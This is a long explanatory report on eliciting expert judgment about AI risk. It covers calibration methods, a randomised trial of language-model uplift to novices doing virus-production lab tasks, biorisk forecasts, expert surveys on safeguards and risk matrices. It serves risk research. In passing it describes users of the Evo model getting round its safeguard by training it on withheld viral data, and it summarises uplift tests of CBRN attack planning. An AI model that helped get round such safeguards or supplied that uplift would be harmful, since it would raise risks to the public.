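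There was also some evidence for the engineers' figure. Feynman cites a range safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. He thought that 1 in 50 might be fair for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Some managers had instead reasoned that because the shuttle carried people, it must be very reliable. Even the engineers may have been optimistic about the early years. At the end of the programme, NASA's safety analysts estimated that the risk of the first flights had been around 1 in 10.

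Motivational bias is a natural explanation for the managers' figure, since they had a launch schedule and a budget to defend, but the record doesn't prove it. Another possible explanation is that they were further from the hardware. Either is a reason for an AI developer to record the estimates of staff who test the safeguards separately from those of the people who decide on the release. At NASA, a single agreed figure would have hidden a thousandfold disagreement. However, the developer's engineers have no track record comparable to 2,900 earlier launches on which to base their estimates.

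### Does weighting experts by performance work?

Analysts have usually judged Cooke's performance weights on the same seed questions used to set them. Robert Clemen objected to this in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008). For 14 past studies, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested the combined answer on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weights would occur about one time in five.

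Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to his method. Suppose an expert's ranges missed the truth on two of ten questions. When the analyst removes one of those two, the expert appears to have missed only one of nine, so the method gives them more weight just when it is tested on a question they missed. It likewise gives less weight to an expert who did well on the removed question.

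Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, therefore held back several questions at once. For 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, they set the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over the possible splits. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good. Performance weights had done better in 32 studies when tested on the same questions used to set them, so part of the earlier advantage was an artefact, as Clemen had suspected.

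The result supports performance weights when good seed questions exist. However, it comes from one of the method's inventors, and it doesn't show whether the same experts are better at estimating rare disasters. Colson and Cooke's data also suggest that combining experts' judgments without testing the experts is risky, because about seven in ten of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, which Hanea and Nane treat as the minimum for good calibration.

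### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The direct test of expert judgment on AI risk concerned uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves a person's success at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the uplift that language models give novices in a laboratory, run by the non-profit Active Site in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the best language models of the time, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling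 DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts and the success rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit.

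| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew most about the laboratory work, were therefore the least accurate, possibly because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

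The ranking of the groups is uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found a p-value of 0.065 for the language-model group and 0.179 for the internet group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. For superforecasters against both kinds of expert, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. This is moderate evidence for the ranking, from one trial. However, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a Forecasting Research Institute study of forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions with known answers.

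The trial was also small, and it is stronger evidence against some forecasts than others. The median forecast of 12% for the internet group implied about nine successes, and if that rate were correct, five or fewer would still occur about 9% of the time. The forecast of 27% for people with language models implied about 21 successes, and at that rate the chance of four or fewer is about one in a million. The forecasters were therefore clearly wrong about how many novices with language models would succeed. They were less clearly wrong about the relative benefit, because their two medians imply that language models multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

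Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. If language models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. The detailed results are somewhat more favourable to the models. About 69% of the people with language models succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without, and the group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the team also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

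Written tests had given forecasters a reason to expect more. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. The novices also needed other skills, such as recognising a wrong answer and handling cells without contaminating them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Experts have also erred in the opposite direction, expecting AI to match virologists on such a test years later than it did, so always shifting their forecasts the same way would not correct them.

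### How the forecasters changed their risk estimates

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again three months later, after telling them the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

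Those 15 had started with a median risk estimate not far below everyone else's, so people who disagreed about what novices can do in a laboratory did not necessarily disagree about the risk. The forecasters still considered such trials relevant. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, they gave a median risk of 0.7%. This fivefold uplift in the laboratory only roughly doubled their estimate of the risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on someone wanting to cause one, obtaining materials and escaping notice.

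The forecasters gave more similar estimates in the second survey, but by then they had seen one another's answers as well as the result. As with Delphi, people can converge without becoming more accurate. Whether or not an outbreak happens in 2028, a single year can hardly distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 0.2%.

### What later trials changed

The trial measured models from mid-2025, and AI developers have since released much stronger ones. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments and assembly method before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly, but many had ordered several fragments and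 then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

This suggests that the low success rate was not due only to a lack of manual skill, which better models would have done little to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a new trial might well find more uplift. The forecasters had expected only slow change. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted a median success rate with language models of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

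Studies of computer-based work have found larger effects than the laboratory trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the report found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Transformer adds that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help in the institute's internal studies, a finding that conflicts more directly with the Active Site result.

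*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of planning by Amazon, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans with or without an unreleased model. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. In each of the four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), they rated at least 19% of the model-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction. But the model improved plans enough to meet the study's main criterion for uplift only in the radiological domain. Experts shown only the model-assisted plans might have reported a danger in every domain, because they would not have seen how well people without the model did using a search engine. Amazon added safeguards, and on a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the study's limits. Nobody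 carried out the plans, so the experts' scores are also judgments of the kind that the virologists got wrong.

The trial closest to the hospital example is reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, and half of the participants had AI models to help them. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants, but most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards. The results suggest that the hospital developer should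 ask about novices and skilled attackers separately, because a single average could hide a large difference between them.

Those models also dated from 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests how quickly such results go out of date. In this pilot, participants spent eight hours making a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight. The task was harmless, and faster programming may not carry over to laboratory work or cyberattacks. But an expert who correctly estimated the uplift from one model would have needed a new estimate for the next.

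### What improves estimates

Feedback reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. After Alpert and Raiffa showed their students how badly they had done, the share of true values outside the 98% ranges fell from 34% to 19% on a new set of questions, when it should have been 2%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, gave people feedback over many sessions of 200 questions each. Nearly all of the improvement came right after the first session, and it carried over to only some other kinds of question. A short practice session is therefore worth holding, though longer training may add little.

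The wording of a question can help about as much. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four-step question that IDEA uses, in which experts state their own confidence in a range. Across three studies of health experts and ecologists, ranges adjusted to 80% confidence contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in most earlier studies.

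The largest body of evidence on how accurately people estimate the probabilities of events comes from the Good Judgment Project, a US government-funded forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, report that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Working in teams helped more, with an average advantage over individuals of 23% according to Tetlock and Gardner (2015) in *Superforecasting*. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts, also cites the tournament as randomised evidence for working in teams.

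In experiments, Delphi groups have usually been more accurate than groups using simpler methods. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed these comparisons in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equal in two. Many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are better evidence about the procedure than about experts' accuracy on a new hazard.

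These gains are small compared with the disagreements a developer may face. The hospital panel's answers ranged from 0.01% to 10%, and improving a Brier score by a tenth would not be enough to determine which end is right. The tournament's questions also resolved within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. A developer can get some of that feedback by having its panel predict the result of every uplift trial and safeguard test before it begins. METR found such predictions very useful in interpreting the laboratory trial. However, this feedback accumulates slowly. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

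## What experts say AI safeguards achieve

Uplift trials give little information about how much safeguards reduce severe harm, so several teams have asked experts instead. The three main studies, published between 2024 and 2026, frame the question very differently.

### Safeguards against a human-caused epidemic

The most specific numbers are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The institute also described 13 abilities that AI might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the estimate. For some abilities, it asked again with safeguards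 in place.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

The last row covers three safeguards applied together. Developers would have to keep the most capable models proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove their protections. They would also defend the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen both customers and orders. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, shortens these to LLM safeguards and mandatory screening, so someone who reads only the abstract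 could miss the requirement to keep models closed.

Taken at face value, the package removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, that is worth at least 850 expected deaths a year. But the gap between two medians may not match any expert's opinion, as three invented experts show:

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction |
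|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Expert 2 | 1.25% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Expert 3 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 20% |

Comparing the median risks with and without safeguards gives a reduction of 68%, which none of the three experts believes. The median of their individual reductions is 20%. To learn how much experts think safeguards help, an analyst should therefore calculate each expert's reduction before combining the estimates.

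Oddly, a good test score also raised the median estimate slightly more than AI that actually enables half of all non-experts to make influenza. The experts may have taken the score as a sign of wider abilities, or the difference may be noise. Either way, the estimates don't clearly track how dangerous each scenario is.

Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

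If the experts' conditional estimate was right, the yearly risk should by then have been about 1.5%. But when the institute later asked the 77 people who forecast the laboratory trial nearly the same question, their median was again 0.3%. The two panels differed, and the later one may have thought that the test mattered less or that safeguards had improved. Still, the conditional estimate poorly predicted what forecasters believed once the condition was met.

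The panels agreed closely on another question. Parry and colleagues asked the 77 forecasters to estimate the risk if half of the novices in a future trial completed the core laboratory tasks. The forecasters' median estimate was 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.25% that the earlier experts gave for a scenario in which half of non-experts could make influenza. The agreement suggests that such panels give repeatable answers to this kind of question, though not necessarily correct ones.

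### "Pragmatic mitigations" against 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of harms. They ran an anonymous three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. Of the 272 AI experts they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

The study divided AI risk into 24 categories, from toxic content to weapons. Experts estimated severity only for the categories they knew about, so the number of experts per category ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or similarly large damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy.

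The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new mitigations for AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Saeri and colleagues gave no further detail because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. Six pilot testers took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures, but the team accepts that experts may have imagined different policies.

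The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four categories with the clearest published figures in both scenarios.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

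"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own goals, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers only harm from people deliberately using AI. "Competitive dynamics" refers to developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems. Two other categories, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), also stayed above 10% with mitigations, bringing the total to five, and every category stayed above 5%.

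The experts' comments suggest why those five remained high. Some wrote that dangerous abilities are hard to predict because they emerge as developers build larger models, and that states and criminals will keep attacking whatever protections exist. Data centres will keep using energy. Others wrote that inequality is deeply entrenched, and that the companies building AI are best placed to profit from it. A content filter would do little about most of these causes. Saeri and colleagues conclude that some of them need competition policy and labour protections instead.

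The 10% line is only a convenient reference level, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the severity scale could move a category across it. Under business as usual, the 95% confidence intervals for the five most severe risks were 9 to 13 percentage points wide. A category at 11% or 12% may therefore not differ from one at 9%, such as the risk that AI pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals.

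The sizes of the reductions are also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may consider some risks easier to reduce, that mitigations may already be under way, or that higher estimates have more room to fall. Room to fall cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimate for competitive dynamics started below those for the other three risks in the table and fell furthest. The study does not identify which policy the experts thought would slow a race between companies, so a regulator could not act on the result.

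Part of the apparent danger may also come from the definition of a catastrophe. One expert thought pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. If the expert added up those losses over five years, the $100 billion total would count as catastrophic, even without a single disaster. The categories also overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. Experts gave 18 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues caution against combining these estimates into an overall risk, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they did not ask experts about the total. Treating the categories as 18 independent risks of exactly 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

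These figures are much higher than the epidemic forecasts. An epidemic risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 1.5% over five years, while the Delphi estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is 21%. Some of the gap is justified because the Delphi category includes costly cyberattacks. Some may arise because Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually concerned and less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

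### Agreement about 27 measures

In an earlier survey, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, experts rated 27 measures one at a time. Of the 303 experts approached, 76 (25%) responded. They used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They could also mark a measure as not feasible.

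Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information received the most agreement from experts, 70% to 91% depending on the risk. Risk assessments before release received 70% to 86%, and outside audits before release 62% to 87%. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs, as the hospital developer's classifier does, received 51% to 84%. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible.

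An agreement rate shows how many experts think a measure works, but not how well they think it works. If all 76 experts believed that incident reports would reduce a risk by 2%, and half believed that filters would reduce it by 80%, incident reports would still rank higher. Several of the most popular measures, such as audits, reduce risk only indirectly.

High agreement was likely from the start, because Uuk and colleagues chose measures with a plausible link to risk reduction, many of which experts had already recommended. They shortened an initial list of 37 measures after 15 workshop participants rated it. People from industry made up 17% of those approached but only 8% of respondents, so the survey may have missed practical objections. Two measures, "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures", also have the same description in the published list. If respondents saw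 that wording, it is impossible to tell from their ratings which of the two they preferred.

Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Almost two-thirds included outside audits, the most popular choice, ahead of incident reports, which had rated highest individually. A developer that can adopt only a few measures would therefore get a somewhat different shortlist from these choices than from the individual ratings.

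### Packages and perfect implementation

All three studies record what experts believe safeguards would do, but none measured the safeguards' effects. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not ask which mitigations would work and suggest a separate Delphi study on that question.

Bundling makes it hard to see which safeguard the experts are relying on. Suppose two experts agree that AI would raise the yearly epidemic risk to 1.25% and that the full package would reduce it to 0.4%. They could still disagree about everything in between, as in this invented example:

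| Safeguards in place | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Model safeguards only | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DNA-order screening only | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.4% |

This disagreement matters to an AI developer, which can protect its own models but cannot make governments regulate DNA companies. The developer's safeguards achieve little until screening is in force if Expert A is right, but provide most of the protection if Expert B is. A developer that quoted only the 0.4% to support a release would be counting protection from a law that might not exist. Harvard's Belfer Center says governments should require screening of all DNA orders.

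The estimates also assume that the measures are fully in force. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a capable regulator supervised them. This usefully separates the value of a measure from the politics of introducing it. But partial implementation may achieve much less than a proportional share of the benefit. For example, if nine out of ten DNA companies screen their orders, an attacker can look for the one that doesn't.

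Even full implementation would leave gaps. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that screening against a list of known dangerous sequences will probably miss new ones designed with AI. It also describes how users of Evo, an AI model for biological design, got round a safeguard by training the model on the harmful viral data that its developers had left out. Experts are therefore answering different questions if some assume only that screening is in place and others assume that it works.

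### Very small probabilities

The difference between 0.3% and 0.4% a year is one extra epidemic in a thousand years. Few people have any experience that would help them tell such probabilities apart, and enough data to do so will take a long time to collect. If the risk were constant, it would take about 240 years without an epidemic to rule out a yearly risk of 1.25% with 95% confidence.

The form of a question can affect estimates far more than the safeguards do. A reader commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the launch post for an earlier tournament by the institute, pointed to an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. Another commenter suggested that the examples of very unlikely events shown with the odds might explain more of the drop than the format.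 In either case, the respondents had no stable number in mind. The result may not apply to specialists estimating the risk of an epidemic, because the experiment doesn't show whether they are as easy to sway and an epidemic is easier to imagine than extinction. A panel organiser could check by asking half of the experts in each format.

Disagreement among experts is also large compared with the effect they attribute to safeguards. In the later survey of 77 forecasters, the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200, while the safeguard package lowered the earlier panel's median by a factor of about three. The reduction may still be meaningful. People who disagree about the size of a risk may agree on what share of it a safeguard removes, although the two medians don't show whether they do.

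### Objections and replies

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research available in late 2024 and found it at an early stage and often speculative. They argue that a confident answer about AI and biological risk needs a sound account of how AI would increase the risk and a robust way to test that account. A probability estimate from an expert panel does not provide either of these on its own. Uplift trials have since tested parts of the path from an AI model to an epidemic, but they have not tested how safeguards affect the whole path.

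Righetti (2025), who also co-wrote the epidemic study, partly answers the objection in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The paper breaks the risk from lone attackers into steps, such as how many people could make a virus and how many would try, so critics can dispute a particular step instead of the total. In this model, AI without safeguards that coached people in both laboratory work and attack planning would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6% for the same two probabilities.

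The uncertainty is still very large. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI coach and 0.15% to 13% with it, and these overlap considerably. The model also draws on a forecasting survey, so its similarity to the panel's estimates does not independently confirm them. Righetti accepts these limits but argues that companies and governments will have to make decisions about AI under "irreducible uncertainty" anyway, and that explicit numbers help them see where experts disagree.

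Another critic, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, doubts that forecasts help with decisions at all. *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* describes forecasting as a solution looking for a problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, and that estimates of how much a safeguard would reduce a risk are often the most useful kind. Most of the evidence for this influence is confidential, so outsiders cannot check it. Even if they could, evidence that companies used the estimates would not show that the estimates were right. The chief executive also admits to being "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI progress.

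Saeri and colleagues anticipate a similar objection by describing their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. That description is fair, but they depart from it when they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. Those frameworks limit the actual probability of a disaster, so the comparison works only if the experts' beliefs are roughly accurate. The case for more safeguards is still reasonable, since even a tenth of the estimated risk would be serious, but the study cannot show that any particular limit has been exceeded.

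### What a decision-maker can use

The rankings are more useful than the probabilities, as long as the decision-maker knows what question produced them. MIT's *Severity & Concern*, the Delphi results page, lets readers rank the 24 risks by how much mitigations reduce their average severity. A government choosing where to commission detailed research could start with that ranking. But the order depends on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when experts named their three greatest concerns and twentieth by estimated severity.

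Disagreement among experts also shows where more evidence could change a decision. If a few experts think a safeguard removes almost none of a risk, the developer should test the weakness they suspect before relying on the median estimate. Developers can do this only if a study publishes each expert's estimate of the risk reduction, or at least the range of estimates, along with the experts' comments.

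Finally, a precise estimate can later be shown to be wrong, as the forecasts about the virology test were. Vague wording makes errors much harder to show. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007, so whether such an attack happened depends on whether those bombs count as chemical attacks.

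The 0.4% estimate is even harder to score, because it applies only if AI reaches a certain ability and governments and developers adopt the whole package. Experts could also predict intermediate outcomes, such as the share of DNA companies that would fill a disguised order for a dangerous sequence. Authorised testers could check these predictions within months, and the results would help show which experts' views on screening deserve more weight.

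## Risk matrices

After a developer has estimated how likely and how severe several harms are, someone has to decide which need action first. Many organisations use a risk matrix for this, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour that determines what the organisation does about risks in that cell. The World Health Organization uses matrices for public health emergencies, and the US Army and many oil companies have their own. Risk matrices are quick to use, but the colours can mislead, especially about how much a safeguard achieves.

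### Building a matrix

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for military projects, describes the usual steps. The team divides each axis into bands, typically three to eight. It can define them in words, such as "remote" or "catastrophic", or in numbers. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) points out that people attach very different probabilities to the same words, so numbers are safer. Numerical bands usually differ by a factor of ten, which makes the scale logarithmic. The team then gives each cell a colour and decides what each colour requires. Finally, it uses estimates from past data, a model or experts to place risks on the grid.

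In the hospital example, severity could be the number of operations that a hospital cancels because of one attempt:

| Likelihood per attempt | Under 10 operations | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| 1% to 10% | green | yellow | yellow | red |
| 0.1% to 1% | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| Under 0.1% | green | green | green | yellow |

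The developer might prohibit release while any risk is red, require a named executive to accept each yellow risk in writing, and require only routine monitoring for green risks.

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected number of cancelled operations per attempt. In this grid, a green risk never exceeds 1 and a red risk is never below 10, but yellow risks overlap with both. For instance, the cell for a 1% to 10% chance of 100 to 1,000 cancelled operations covers expected values from 1 to 100. In its guide, the Ministry of Defence advises against using a matrix to check whether a system meets a numerical safety target, because every cell has a hundredfold range when the bands are tenfold.

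A risk can be hard to place on a matrix because one event can have many outcomes. Suppose 8% of attempts succeed, and four-fifths of those successes cancel fewer than ten operations while the rest cancel more than 1,000. Following the same instructions, one analyst might record the most likely outcome (6.4%, "under 10"), which is green, while another records the worst outcome (1.6%, "over 1,000"), which is red. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), one of the best-known critiques of the method, warns that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings for this kind of reason.

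The analyst can also change a colour by dividing a risk into smaller ones, which the guide calls "accident splitting". A 12% chance of cancelling several hundred operations is red. If the analyst instead lists ransomware, deleted records and disabled telephones as separate accidents with a 4% chance each, all three are yellow, although the hospital is no safer.

### What a consistent grid looks like

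Cox asked when the colours of a matrix agree with the size of the risk, which he took to be likelihood multiplied by severity. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains his three requirements:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a risk that grows steadily in both likelihood and severity cannot go from green to red without passing through another colour.
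- Consistent colouring: equal risks have the same colour, as far as a grid allows.

A grid cannot fully meet the third requirement. Lines of equal risk slope downwards, because a more severe harm must be less likely to pose the same risk, but the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore applies the requirement only to red and green and exempts the colours in between.

These modest requirements leave little choice about the colours. For example, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, and two adjacent cells cover likelihoods of 0.5 to 0.75. The left cell is green and covers severities of 0.25 to 0.5, while the right cell is red and covers severities of 0.5 to 0.75. A risk near the top right corner of the green cell could have a severity of 0.49 and a likelihood of 0.74, a product of 0.36. A risk near the bottom left corner of the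 red cell could have 0.51 for both, a product of 0.26. The green risk is larger, so the grid violates weak consistency.

Nor can a red cell be in the bottom row or the left column, because those cells contain risks close to zero. It follows that a consistent matrix needs at least three colours, and that no two-by-two matrix can satisfy betweenness. For a three-colour grid with four equal bands on each axis, Cox's requirements permit only one pattern:

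| Likelihood | Severity 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 0 to 0.25 | green | green | green | green |

The bottom row can give a rare catastrophe a lower rating than a harm that carries less risk. A harm of the greatest possible severity with a likelihood of 0.2 has a risk of 0.2 and is green, while a harm with 0.3 on both scales has a risk of only 0.09 and is yellow. Equal bands also suit AI harms badly, because the harms range from a few cancelled operations to a million deaths and nearly all of them would fall in the left column. On a grid with tenfold bands, lines of equal risk run diagonally from cell to cell, so the colours can follow them. The hospital grid does this and meets the first two requirements,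 though it still rates a catastrophe with a likelihood below 0.1% as only yellow.

Even a grid with sensible colours can reliably rank few pairs of risks. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. For example, in a two-by-two grid with each axis cut at 0.5, the low cell holds risks up to 0.25, the high cell holds risks from 0.25 upwards, and the two medium cells hold anything from 0 to 0.5. The colours therefore give a certain order only when one hazard is in the high cell and the other is in the low cell. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, the chance of drawing such a pair is 2 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 12.5%. The four-by-four pattern above has seven green cells and four red ones out of 16, which raises the chance to 2 × 7/16 × 4/16, or about 22%. For the other 78% or so of pairs, the colours either match or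 give an order that may be wrong.

### Ratings that are worse than chance

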